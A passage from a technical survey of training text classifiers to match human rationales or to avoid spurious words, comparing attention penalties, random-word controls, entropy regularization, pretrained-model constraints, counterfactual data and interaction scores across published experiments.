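| Attention, constrained | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 |
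| Rollout, constrained | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 |
| Gradient, constrained | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 |

The attention penalty raised the agreement between top-layer attention and the rationales from 35.6 to 78.6, but DecompX's agreement with the rationales barely changed, going from 58.5 to 58.4. Anyone who looked only at attention would have concluded that the model had learned to rely on the marked words. Ferreira and colleagues also measured agreement at each layer and found that the penalty had affected only the top one.

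A classifier can satisfy the explanation loss and still rely on a shortcut, because attention in the top layer acts on vectors that lower layers have already mixed. Suppose a reviewer writes "Spielberg made a moving film", an annotator marks "moving", and the classifier has a shortcut that relies on "Spielberg". A lower layer can copy information about "Spielberg" to the position of "moving". If the top layer then gives all its attention to that position, the explanation loss is zero, but the prediction still depends on the director's name. Ferreira and colleagues call this "hacking" the explanation loss, though it involves no intent. Training finds a change that lowers the loss without disturbing the rest of the computation.

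Attention rollout makes this particular detour visible. It averages each layer's attention matrix $A^l$ with the identity matrix $I$, because every position also keeps its own vector, and multiplies the results from the top layer $L$ down to the first:

$$R = \tilde A^{L}\,\tilde A^{L-1}\cdots \tilde A^{1}, \qquad \tilde A^{l} = \tfrac12 A^{l} + \tfrac12 I.$$

The importance scores are the row of $R$ for the classification marker. In a two-layer version of the example, the top layer passes half of the marker's score to "moving", and the lower layer divides that half equally between "moving" and "Spielberg". Both words score 0.25, and the marker keeps the remaining 0.5. To lower the loss further, training has to change the attention in the lower layer as well. Rollout is still imperfect because it tracks attention weights and not the content they carry, so it would give the same scores if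 the model ignored what "moving" itself contributed.

Training with a rollout penalty should therefore affect the whole model, but it barely changed even the rollout scores, which rose from 27.9 to 28.7, because of how the researchers balanced the two losses. They chose $\lambda$ from 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 using the classification loss, which favours models that largely ignore the explanation loss when the two conflict. The rollout loss ended at 0.064, twice the 0.032 reached by a model trained on the explanation loss alone.

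### Forcing the scores to match

Ferreira and colleagues then required the explanation loss to stay close to its minimum:

$$\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta) \le b.$$

The bound $b$ is set slightly above the lowest explanation loss that training on that loss alone could reach. In practice, $\lambda$ changes during training and grows while the explanation loss exceeds the bound.

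Constraining top-layer attention still left DecompX unchanged, so constraining a local method more strongly doesn't solve the problem. Constraining rollout raised agreement with the rationales for every method, including DecompX (from 58.5 to 76.9), and across the layers of the model. But F1 fell from 94.4% to 91.1% on SST-2 and by 1.4 to 2.5 points on each of the unfamiliar collections. Constraining input × gradient was worse. Only about one run in three lowered both losses, and F1 on long film reviews fell to 75.8%, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

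The penalty that improved results on unfamiliar data had little effect on which words the model relied on, while the constraint that did change this made the results worse. Ferreira and colleagues also could not use a model's agreement with rationales to predict how well it would classify unfamiliar reviews. They conclude that reliance on the marked words probably does not cause the gains.

The fall in F1 doesn't prove that relying on the right words is harmful, because the targets are questionable. SST-2's annotators rated the sentiment of phrases rather than marking reasons, and researchers derived the rationales from these ratings by a rule. The target also gives all marked words in a text equal importance, which Joshi and colleagues consider unrealistic. A constraint that only requires marked words to rank above unmarked ones might reduce accuracy less, but Ferreira and colleagues did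 not try one, and they studied only one model and one task.

Their results rule out using the guided scores as evidence of success. Yet *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a model trained to match its attention to human rationales, then presents the words with the highest attention as the model's own rationale for each prediction.

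### Random words as a comparison

If the gains don't come from relying on the marked words, they might come from having a penalty at all. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (*BERT, are you paying attention?*, 2026) tested this by marking random words in each training text instead. They marked as many words as the annotators had, avoiding the annotators' words where possible. They trained BERT and DeBERTa, a later model of similar design, with a penalty on top-layer attention. They tried five loss functions, ran each setting three times, and tuned $\lambda$ over a much wider range than Ferreira and colleagues did.

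On ordinary data, random words often worked as well as the annotators' words. The table gives the lowest and highest F1 among the five loss functions for BERT trained on film reviews.

| Training | 500 reviews | All 1,472 reviews | All reviews, tested on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Human rationales | 0.81–0.92 | 0.91–0.95 | 0.79–0.82 |
| Random words | 0.80–0.92 | 0.88–0.94 | 0.78–0.81 |

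With 500 reviews, ordinary training varied greatly between runs (a standard deviation of 0.16), so here too the penalty seems to have helped partly by preventing bad runs. Some comparisons on small datasets reflect the training settings more than the rationales. For one loss on 200 SST-2 reviews, the automatic search chose a learning rate of 0.00000001, at which BERT learns almost nothing, and F1 was 0.46 with human rationales and 0.47 with random words.

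Herrewijnen and colleagues suspected that the penalty works as noise that makes it harder for the model to memorise its training data. To check, they shuffled the labels, so that a model could fit them only by memorising. Ordinary BERT began to memorise them after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. With the penalty, neither model did, and the curves were very similar whether the penalty used human rationales or random words. This supports the idea that the penalty reduces overfitting in general. Not every extra loss helps, though, since a penalty that only spreads attention evenly performed about the same as ordinary training.

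Hate speech detection was a partial exception. DeBERTa reached an F1 of 0.39 after ordinary training on 500 posts from HateXplain, a collection with marked rationales. Four of the five losses raised this to between 0.69 and 0.71 with human rationales but only to between 0.45 and 0.64 with random words, so the annotators' choices mattered. The gain did not carry over to sentences from Stormfront, where the models trained with human rationales scored between 0.29 and 0.36 under all five losses, against 0.47 for ordinary training. With the full training set of about 14,000 posts, human rationales and random words again gave almost the same F1 on HateXplain.

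### Planted punctuation

Ordinary reviews may not contain a shortcut strong enough for rationales to have a visible effect. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore planted one in 25%, 50% or 75% of a training set of 500 film reviews. They replaced full stops and question marks with exclamation marks in positive reviews, and full stops and exclamation marks with question marks in negative reviews.

The models were tested on unmodified reviews and on reviews with the punctuation reversed, so that positive reviews had the question marks. Each pair of numbers below gives BERT's F1 on the unmodified reviews, then on the reversed ones. The KL loss measures the difference between two distributions, and the order loss only requires marked words to rank above the others.

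| Training | 25% planted | 50% planted | 75% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.89 / 0.07 | 0.83 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.00 |
| Human rationales, squared error | 0.90 / 0.27 | 0.86 / 0.07 | 0.83 / 0.01 |
| Random words, squared error | 0.86 / 0.09 | 0.80 / 0.00 | 0.57 / 0.00 |
| Human rationales, KL loss | 0.91 / 0.11 | 0.88 / 0.06 | 0.82 / 0.00 |
| Random words, KL loss | 0.89 / 0.08 | 0.73 / 0.00 | 0.62 / 0.00 |
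| Human rationales, order loss | 0.87 / 0.07 | 0.75 / 0.01 | 0.76 / 0.00 |
| Random words, order loss | 0.84 / 0.07 | 0.85 / 0.02 | 0.77 / 0.00 |

When 75% of the reviews were altered, ordinary BERT learned little apart from the punctuation and scored an F1 of only 0.55 on unmodified reviews. With the squared-error loss, human rationales raised this to 0.83, while random words raised it only to 0.57. With the order loss, random words did just as well as human rationales.

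The results on the reversed reviews were less favourable. When half or more of the training reviews contained the shortcut, BERT still labelled almost every reversed review wrongly, even with human rationales. With the penalty, the model learned to recognise sentiment when the punctuation was uninformative, but it still followed the punctuation when the two conflicted. Herrewijnen and colleagues describe this as lower sensitivity to spurious correlations, which is fair for the unmodified reviews and the 25% setting, but the penalty left the model's reliance on the shortcut mostly intact.

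With half of the reviews altered, F1 on reversed reviews improved as the penalty weight $\lambda$ increased, but only when annotators had chosen the marked words. Even without the penalty, DeBERTa relied less on the punctuation. With 75% of the reviews altered, its F1 on reversed reviews was 0.05 after ordinary training. With a penalty based on the mean absolute error, it was 0.20 for random words and 0.37 for human rationales. The last figure had a standard deviation of 0.24 over three runs, so the advantage over random words is uncertain.

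### Checking one importance method with another

The three main studies support only a limited claim for human rationales. An attention penalty can improve results on unfamiliar data, but random words produce similar gains, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the model has learned from the annotators. The best evidence that it has comes from the experiment with planted punctuation, where a penalty on top-layer attention changed the model's predictions. Ferreira and colleagues found a penalty on the same attention easy to satisfy but saw little change, possibly because their reviews had no planted shortcut and they used a narrow range of $\lambda$ in the ordinary form of training.

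Comparing importance methods exposed the problem with top-layer attention, but the methods used as checks have weaknesses too. ALTI is computed partly from the top layer's attention, so it is not fully independent of the guided scores. This may be why it rose from 59.0 to 64.5 under the attention penalty while DecompX did not move. Ferreira and colleagues confirmed that ALTI and DecompX identify words that affect the prediction, but only on models with ordinary training, and a penalty could change how well the methods work.

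High agreement with rationales also doesn't show that a model uses the marked words to judge sentiment. When Ferreira and colleagues trained a model only on the rollout loss, it never learned to tell positive from negative reviews, but its DecompX agreement was 77.1, close to the 76.9 of the constrained model that could classify them. A high score shows only that information from the marked words reaches the output.

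An importance method can also fail to detect an important change in a model. Herrewijnen and colleagues checked their models with SHAP, which estimates a word's average effect on the output across many combinations of masked words. In the 75% punctuation experiment, human rationales with squared error raised F1 on unmodified reviews from 0.55 to 0.83, but SHAP's agreement with the rationales rose only from 0.54 to 0.55.

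The measure of agreement may partly explain this. A review in this dataset has about 490 tokens (words, word fragments and punctuation marks), and annotators marked 33 of them. If 25 of the others are sentence endings, moving those 25 from the top of the ranking to the bottom would raise the agreement by only about 0.05. A score averaged over so many tokens is weak evidence about one particular shortcut, whereas the reversed reviews tested the punctuation directly.

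Herrewijnen and colleagues report that using rollout instead of top-layer attention made no significant difference to their results. But they did not constrain the explanation loss to stay near its minimum, the condition under which rollout affected the whole model in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments. It is therefore unknown whether rollout with this constraint would remove a planted shortcut and, if so, whether that would justify the loss of accuracy.

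## Incomplete word lists and methods that need no list

A penalty on listed words affects other words only indirectly, if at all. Kennedy and colleagues chose their 25 identity words from posts on Gab, so a classifier for another kind of abuse may rely on words that the list leaves out. In *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of missing words by withholding some from the list, and proposed a penalty that needs no list.

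### Withholding two words

They fine-tuned BERT on 4,000 English tweets, of which 45% were misogynistic. The test used 1,464 template sentences, half of them hateful, built around 12 words for women, such as "girl", "wife" and "she".

*Subgroup AUC* is the AUC within the sentences containing one of these words, averaged over the 12 words. It does not detect a shortcut that raises all the scores for a word equally. *BPSN AUC* ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares harmless sentences containing one word with hateful sentences containing the other words, so it does detect such a shortcut. The table gives averages over ten runs, in per cent.

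| Training | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | F1 on real tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 71.0 | 66.6 | 69.6 |
| SOC penalty, full list | 78.1 | 76.6 | 57.4 |
| SOC penalty, two words withheld | 68.6 | 67.4 | 51.1 |
| Attention entropy penalty (no list) | 80.1 | 75.2 | 70.9 |

The withheld words were "woman" and "women", the only listed words that appear in the templates. Without them, the benefit of the sampling and occlusion (SOC) penalty disappeared.

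Even the full list covered only two of the 12 tested words. Those two could account for the whole 7.1-point gain only if plain BERT had scored below about 57 on both. Some of the benefit therefore probably extended to unlisted words such as "girl", much as "mosques" became less important on Gab. A list may not need to include every word, as long as it includes a closely related one.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Attanasio and colleagues report a standard deviation of 37% across runs with the SOC penalty, but don't say which measure it refers to. If the standard deviation of subgroup AUC across runs were more than about 11 points, the drop from 78.1 to 68.6 would be less than twice its standard error.

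The F1 scores also suggest a problem besides the word list. With "woman" and "women" removed, the remaining words, such as "allah" and "mexican", should rarely occur in tweets about women, so the model should behave much like plain BERT. But its F1 was 18 points lower. The SOC models used Kennedy and colleagues' training settings, which may not have suited these tweets.

The SOC penalty made the bias worse on another collection of tweets, which has many kinds of target. It lowered subgroup AUC from 69.4 to 56.2, while the entropy penalty raised it to 74.3. Only 9 of the 50 identity terms in that test are on the SOC list, which could explain a lack of improvement but not a fall of 13 points. The training settings may again be responsible, because Kennedy and colleagues gave extra weight to hateful posts, and 88% of these tweets are hateful.

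### Letting the list grow during training

Lists of identity terms also miss other kinds of spurious words. In *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) separate identity words from other spurious words in hate speech data and find that the two groups need different treatments. Masking works well for fairness, but accuracy on other platforms is harder to improve.

In *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection*, Bose, Aletras and colleagues (2022) rebuild the list after every pass through the training data. They find words that are highly important in texts the classifier wrongly flags, drop any that are also important in texts it correctly flags, and keep those that rank high across the whole training set. They do the same for missed hate speech. The next pass penalises the importance of the remaining words. This can catch words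 that no list of identity terms would contain, such as "genocide" in "Genocide is never ok".

They trained BERT on one of three hate speech collections and tested it on another. Averaged over the six pairings, F1 was 57.3% for plain BERT, 57.6% with an integrated gradients (IG) penalty on a fixed list and 58.9% with the same penalty on the changing list. The gain is small, and the fixed list did just as well as the changing one when the importance score was based on attention instead of IG. The method also needs about 1,000 labelled texts from the new source, because it uses the classifier's mistakes on them to find the spurious words.

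### Rewarding wide attention

Attanasio and colleagues start from the idea that a model with a shortcut on "girl" builds its internal vector for "girl" mostly from the word itself and ignores the rest of the sentence. Their penalty pushes every token to draw on more of the text:

1. In each layer, average the attention weights over the heads. Call the result $a'_{ij}$, the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$.
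2. Turn these averages into probabilities with a softmax, $a_{ij} = e^{a'_{ij}} / \sum_k e^{a'_{ik}}$.
3. Compute the entropy $H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij}\log a_{ij}$, which is low when the token attends to few others and highest when it attends to all of them equally.
4. Average $H_i$ over the tokens to get $H^\ell$ for layer $\ell$.
5. Subtract the sum over the layers from the classification loss, so that wider attention lowers the total:

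$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} - \alpha \sum_\ell H^\ell.$$

This method has no target for any particular word, so it is not an explanation loss in the usual sense. It covers all 12 of BERT's layers, which avoids the weakness of penalising only top-layer attention. Like attention rollout, though, it ignores the content that the attention weights carry.

The softmax in step 2 makes the penalty very weak. The averaged weights already lie between 0 and 1, so the softmax flattens them. In a ten-token text, a token that attends to a single position has an entropy of 2.23, compared with 2.30 for one that attends equally to all ten. With the chosen strength of $\alpha = 0.01$, going from the narrowest to the widest attention in all 12 layers lowers the loss by only 0.009, which is about the classification loss on a text whose correct label already has a probability of 99%.

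The penalty can still affect the model late in training, when the classification loss is close to zero. But the entropy model also trained for a fixed 20 passes, while plain BERT stopped once its validation loss no longer improved, so some of the difference between them may come from the longer training.

### Reading off suspect words

Entropy can also help find shortcuts. Attanasio and colleagues run an ordinary fine-tuned classifier over its training texts, average each word's entropy over all its occurrences, and treat the words with the lowest averages as possible shortcuts. They exclude words that appear in fewer than 1% of the texts.

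For the misogyny tweets, the ten suspect words include "girls", "stupid", "shut" and "trying", and most of the others are sexual insults. "Girls" is a plausible shortcut, but the insults are often good evidence of misogyny. The ten do not include "woman" or "women", the words whose absence mattered so much in the earlier experiment. The researchers warn against treating such lists as complete.

The ranking may also depend heavily on text length. Under the formula above, the lowest possible entropy in an 11-token text is 2.33, which is higher than the highest possible entropy in a ten-token text. A longer text always has higher entropy than a shorter one, so a word that tends to occur in short tweets will look suspicious however the model treats it. The paper describes no correction for this.

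### Whether wide attention is fairer

The entropy penalty needs no list of identity terms, but it assumes that shortcuts come from narrow attention. In *Should We Attend More or Less?*, Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023) point out that widening a model's attention can also make it attend to stereotyped words it had ignored. They tested BERT and RoBERTa on three datasets of sexist or toxic text and measured how much the share of flagged template sentences changed when they swapped the gender words.

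They first multiplied the attention scores of trained models by a constant. Constants below 1 spread attention, while those above 1 concentrate it. Spreading attention gave the fairest results in four of the six combinations of model and dataset, and concentrating it was fairest in the other two, both of which used RoBERTa. They also trained models with Attanasio and colleagues' penalty. Fairness improved in only one of the six combinations, by 0.3%, and fell by up to 3.3% in the others, although most of these changes were within the variation between runs.

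Zayed and colleagues choose the direction and strength of their adjustment by measuring fairness on sentences with swapped gender words. This works better, but it again requires knowing which group is at risk.

Attanasio and colleagues' F1 scores on the templates are less favourable than the AUC values, because AUC does not depend on the threshold the classifier uses to separate hateful from harmless sentences. For the misogyny templates, the average F1 scores imply that BERT wrongly flagged a little over half of the harmless sentences both with and without the entropy penalty. For the collection with many targets, they imply that adding the penalty raised this share from roughly a quarter to more than nine in ten. The penalty improved the ranking of sentences, but a moderator using the classifier as trained would have seen no fewer false alarms.

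### Staying close to the pretrained model

Another list-free approach is to examine how fine-tuning changes the model's representations of words. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues selected Amazon reviews so that "book" was associated with positive labels and "movie" with negative ones. They fed each word in the vocabulary to RoBERTa on its own and compared the resulting vectors. Before fine-tuning, the nearest neighbours of "movie" included "film" and "music"; afterwards, they included "flawed" and "disappointing".

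The *spurious score* of a word measures this shift. It is the change in the classifier's average prediction when the word's 100 nearest neighbours from before fine-tuning are replaced by its 100 nearest neighbours from afterwards. "Movie" scored 67.4 after training on the selected reviews and 0.09 after training on a random sample. "Film", which had no planted link, scored 0.03 in both cases.

Since the pretrained model has never seen the labels, it cannot have learned a shortcut from them. Chew and colleagues therefore limit how far fine-tuning can move the model away from its pretrained state, a family of methods they call NFL ("doN't Forget your Language"). They tried four versions:

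- **Frozen model:** only the output layer learns.
- **Constrained outputs:** a penalty grows as each token's vector turns away from the one the pretrained model gives it.
- **Constrained parameters:** a penalty grows as the model's parameters move away from their pretrained values.
- **Prompt-tuning:** the model stays frozen, but training adjusts extra vectors placed alongside the text.

The table shows accuracy in per cent. The first number in each pair comes from test data with the planted link, and the second from texts that contain the planted words without the link. In the toxicity data, the planted word was "people".

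| Training | Amazon reviews | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7 / 53.3 | 86.5 / 50.3 |
| Frozen model | 89.5 / 77.3 | 75.3 / 70.3 |
| Constrained outputs | 92.9 / 85.7 | 78.9 / 73.4 |
| Constrained parameters | 95.3 / 91.3 | 84.8 / 80.9 |
| Prompt-tuning | 94.2 / 92.9 | 82.5 / 78.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on unbiased data | 94.8 / 95.6 | 85.2 / 82.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning did no better than guessing once the link was gone. Constraining the parameters recovered most of the lost accuracy with little downside, and none of the four versions required a list of spurious words. This is much stronger evidence than the entropy results, but it concerns planted words that were common in the data. Chew and colleagues found similar shifts in meaning for natural shortcuts, such as "gay" moving towards swear words in toxicity data, but they did not test whether NFL improves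 accuracy on them.

The choice of penalty strength may also have relied on some knowledge of the shortcut. Chew and colleagues set it to 15,000 after comparing accuracy with and without the planted link at strengths from 1 to 20,000. A developer who does not suspect a shortcut cannot make that comparison. The method also preserves any shortcut the model learned in pretraining, such as the tendency of some larger models to agree with the user's opinion.

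The spurious score can also produce a list of possibly spurious words. For film reviews, human judges agreed that 53% of the top 50 words had no causal relation to the label. The figure for Wang and colleagues' comparison of datasets was 32%. One of the words the judges confirmed as spurious was "not", which a classifier needs to read "not good" correctly, so penalising even a confirmed word can be a mistake.

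In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and Ren (2025) look for signs of a shortcut in whole examples instead of words. They observe that examples affected by spurious features are more scattered in the model's internal space, and use this to find and remove the features without needing labels for them. The method raised worst-group accuracy by more than 20% over ordinary training on image and text benchmarks.

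### Texts that people have edited

People can also supply their knowledge through the training data, without a penalty or a word list. Kaushik and colleagues did this by adding their label-reversing rewrites of film reviews to the training set. A word like "horror" usually stays in both versions of a review, so it appears equally often with each label and stops predicting either, even though nobody identified it as spurious.

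BERT trained on 1,700 original reviews and their rewritten versions did better on unfamiliar data than BERT trained on 3,400 original reviews. Accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp. Each review took about five minutes to edit, and the whole project, including a similar dataset for natural language inference (NLI), cost $10,778.

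The same balancing affects genuine features that the editors leave unchanged. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give the example of a picture caption about a lady whose two children are eating pizza. The sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from the caption. An editor makes it false by changing "eating" to "drinking". Changing "two" to "three" would also have made it false, but in the edited pair "two" appears with both labels, so a model learns to ignore the number.

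They show this in a simple linear model. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let a genuine feature $x_2$ have the average value $y\mu_2$. If the editors change other features and leave $x_2$ alone, every edited copy keeps its value of $x_2$ but gets the opposite label. Over originals and copies together,

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,x_2] = \tfrac12\mu_2 - \tfrac12\mu_2 = 0,$$

exactly as for a spurious feature. Training on the edits can then be worse than not using them at all. Under their assumptions, Joshi and He find that this happens when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the genuine signal.

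They tested the prediction with RoBERTa on the NLI data. They sorted the edits by type and trained the model on either 700 original pairs plus 700 edits of a single type, or 1,400 ordinary pairs. The table gives percentage accuracy on test pairs that editors had changed in a particular way.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Number changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
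| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Edits that replace phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by 4 points but lowered it by 14 on changes of negation. Training on phrase replacements, the broadest type of edit, reduced accuracy the least. With the amount of data held constant, accuracy on a different NLI dataset rose as the researchers included more types of edit.

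The pattern was weaker for yes-or-no questions about a passage. There, a model trained with word replacements beat the ordinary model on every type of edit tested. Only 683 of the model's 9,427 training examples were edits, so it could still learn about unedited features from the rest.

The editors also introduced shortcuts. Adding "not" is an easy way to make one sentence contradict another, and contradictions were even more common among edited sentences with a negation than among original sentences with one. On test pairs where a negation does not signal contradiction, accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs and 55.7% after training on edited ones.

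For NLI, the edits may not be worth collecting as training data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data, which takes crowd workers about as long to write. Joshi and He found a benefit only below about 2,000 examples.

Language models can produce edits more cheaply than crowd workers. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that looser machine-written rewrites worked better than crowd workers' minimal ones on most of the unfamiliar sentiment data, which fits the view that variety matters. But *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) tested machine-written edits in six languages and found that errors in the edits still limited the gains.

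In hate speech detection, edits can strengthen the shortcut that the SOC penalty targets. Often the easiest way to make a sexist tweet harmless is to remove the word for women, which teaches a classifier to associate that word with sexism. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) tested BERT on tweets containing gendered words. Replacing part of the training data with edited tweets raised F1 from 0.57 to 0.65, but it also raised the share of harmless tweets that the model flagged from 16% to 37%.

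For hate speech in general, false alarms rose from 36% to 43% on tweets mentioning identity terms but fell from 24% to 8% on HateCheck, a set of purpose-built test sentences. The fall was partly because the model now recognised praise such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". When Sen and colleagues compared types of edit on HateCheck, changes to identity words produced the most false alarms. Mixing them with other changes, such as added negations, reduced false alarms without lowering F1.

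## A two-word example: what importance penalties do to word combinations

Identity terms often affect the label only in combination with other words, so a penalty should stop a classifier from reacting to the term alone while leaving it able to recognise the combination. With a model of only two words, we can work out by hand which penalties can do this. The model is only an illustration, and transformers such as BERT differ from it in important ways.

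Let $x_1$ be 1 if a text contains "immigrants" and 0 otherwise, let $x_2$ be the same for "exterminate", and let the hate score be

$$s = a x_1 + b x_2 + c\, x_1 x_2.$$

Here $a$ is the effect of the identity term alone, $b$ the effect of the hostile word alone, and $c$ the extra effect when both appear. "We will exterminate the rats" is harmless and "we will exterminate the immigrants" is not, so a good classifier needs $c$ to be large and $a$ to be near zero. Suppose ordinary training produces $a = 4$, $b = 1$ and $c = 3$, and the classifier flags scores above 2. It correctly flags the combination, which scores 8, but also flags every harmless text about immigrants, which scores 4.

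### Three scores for the same word

Masking "immigrants" lowers the score by $a + c x_2$, so the word's occlusion importance is 4 without the hostile word and 7 with it.

Integrated gradients (IG) follows a path from the empty input. At a fraction $t$ of the way along, the gradient for the first word is $a + c\,t\,x_2$, and its average over the path is

$$\int_0^1 (a + c\,t\,x_2)\,dt = a + \tfrac12 c x_2.$$

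IG credits the other half of the combination to the hostile word. The importance of "immigrants" is 4 alone and 5.5 beside "exterminate".

Sampling and occlusion (SOC) replaces the neighbouring words, so it makes no difference whether "exterminate" was originally there. If the language model proposes it with probability $p$, the importance is

$$p(a + c) + (1-p)a = a + cp.$$

With $p = 0.2$, this is 4.6 in both texts.

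### What each penalty removes

The explanation loss covers training texts with and without the hostile word. For the occlusion score to be zero in both kinds of text, $a$ and $a + c$ must both be zero, so $c$ must be zero. IG leads to the same result, because $a$ and $a + c/2$ must both be zero. SOC imposes only one condition, $a = -cp$, which leaves $c$ free. If $c$ stays at 3, $a$ becomes −0.6.

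The table shows the scores when each penalty succeeds completely and $b$ stays at 1.

| Words in the text | Ordinary training | Occlusion or IG score at zero | SOC score at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Immigrants" only | 4 | 0 | −0.6 |
| "Exterminate" only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 8 | 1 | 3.4 |

All three penalties stop the false alarm, but with occlusion or IG the classifier also misses the call for extermination. Training could raise $b$ above 2 to catch it, but the classifier would then flag the sentence about rats. With SOC, the identity term lowers the score by 0.6 on its own and raises it by 2.4 beside the hostile word, so its average effect is zero when $p = 0.2$. This shows how the SOC penalty could let a model use identity terms together with their context, as Kennedy and colleagues suggest, and is consistent with the lower F1 they measured with the occlusion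 penalty on Gab.

SOC also preserves spurious combinations. Suppose $x_2$ is "border", a word that appears in hateful posts about immigrants and in ordinary news about them, and let $b$ be 0. Even with the SOC score at zero, a news report containing both words scores 2.4, and the classifier flags it. An occlusion penalty would remove this shortcut, but it would also remove the legitimate combination.

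### Penalties of finite strength

A real penalty only pushes scores towards zero. Let $q$ be the share of texts mentioning immigrants that also contain the hostile word. For any $c$, training can choose the $a$ that makes the average penalty smallest, and what remains is the pressure on $c$ itself:

- **Occlusion:** $c^2 q(1-q)$
- **IG:** $\tfrac14 c^2 q(1-q)$
- **SOC with $K$ samples:** $\tfrac1K c^2 p(1-p)$

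The SOC term comes from sampling error, since a few samples rarely contain the hostile word in exactly the right proportion. With $c = 3$, $p = q = 0.2$ and the five samples that Kennedy and colleagues used in training, the terms are 1.44 for occlusion, 0.36 for IG and 0.29 for SOC. IG and SOC are therefore much closer than the calculation with scores of exactly zero suggests. The effect of the penalty also depends heavily on its strength $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, even the occlusion term adds only 0.14 to the loss, whereas at the one million that Liu and Avci used with IG, the penalty would suppress almost any combination.

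SOC also protects combinations less well when $p$ varies between texts, which it does because Jin and colleagues sample replacements that suit the phrase and the rest of the sentence. If $p$ is 0.1 in one text and 0.4 in another, both scores can be zero only if $c$ is zero, although the pressure on $c$ is weak (0.20 with these numbers).

Kennedy and colleagues set the context window to 5 during training, compared with 20 when they analysed finished models. A hostile word outside the window stays in the text, so its effect on the SOC score is calculated exactly as in occlusion. The penalty should therefore damage combinations of distant words more than combinations of nearby ones.

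### Scoring the combination itself

To treat "exterminate" and "border" differently, a penalty needs a separate score for the combination. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations*, define the interaction score of two phrases $u$ and $v$ as

$$I(u,v) = \phi(u) - \phi_{-v}(u),$$

where $\phi_{-v}(u)$ is the importance of $u$ after masking $v$. With occlusion, the interaction score of the two words is $(a + c) - a = c$. In terms of the model's outputs, it is

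$$s(1,1) - s(0,1) - s(1,0) + s(0,0) = 8 - 1 - 4 + 0 = 3.$$

The same definition gives $c/2$ with IG. With SOC, the sampler must leave $v$ in place, or it will replace the word whose effect the score is supposed to measure.

A developer can now set the importance of "immigrants" alone to zero, leave its interaction with "exterminate" untouched and penalise its interaction with "border". A person still has to decide which combination is legitimate, because this can't be determined from the score. Yao and colleagues added this kind of interaction penalty when training hate speech and sentiment classifiers.

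Other measures divide the credit differently. *Integrated Hessians*, which Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) introduced in *Explaining Explanations*, applies IG to its own output and so measures how much one word contributes to the importance of another:

$$\Gamma_{12} = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 s}{\partial x_1 \partial x_2}\,d\alpha\,d\beta = \frac{c}{4}.$$

The term for the words in the opposite order is equal, and the remaining half of $c$ goes to the two words' individual effects. All the terms add up to the model's output.

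Janizek and colleagues use a function that is 1 when exactly one of two features is present to show why single-word scores can be misleading. In the two-word model, this function has $a = b = 1$ and $c = -2$. When both features are present, each has an IG score of $1 - 1 = 0$, although removing either one would change the output. An IG penalty would therefore have nothing to correct in that text. They also compared two sentiment classifiers on "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT correctly classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A convolutional network classified it as negative, and its interactions were mostly negative, including the one between "movie" and "bad".

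*Shapley interactions*, which come from game theory, average the four-output difference above over every possible selection of the other words. The two-word model has no other words, so the result is $c$. The exact calculation is infeasible for long texts. Janizek and colleagues estimated that even an approximation with 200 samples would take 1,000 hours for all pairs of 500 features in 1,000 inputs.

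*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) separates finding a combination from scoring it. Its method, Archipelago, detects an interaction by squaring the four-output difference, which gives $c^2$. It then scores the pair by its effect in an otherwise empty text, which gives $a + b + c$. The interaction $c$ and the score $a + b + c$ can have opposite signs. For example, "bad" and "awful" in one review partly repeat each other, so their interaction is positive, but the pair's score is clearly negative. The number of model runs Archipelago needs grows with the square of the text's length, reaching roughly 10,000 for 100 words, while a single pair chosen in advance needs only four.

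### Contextual decomposition

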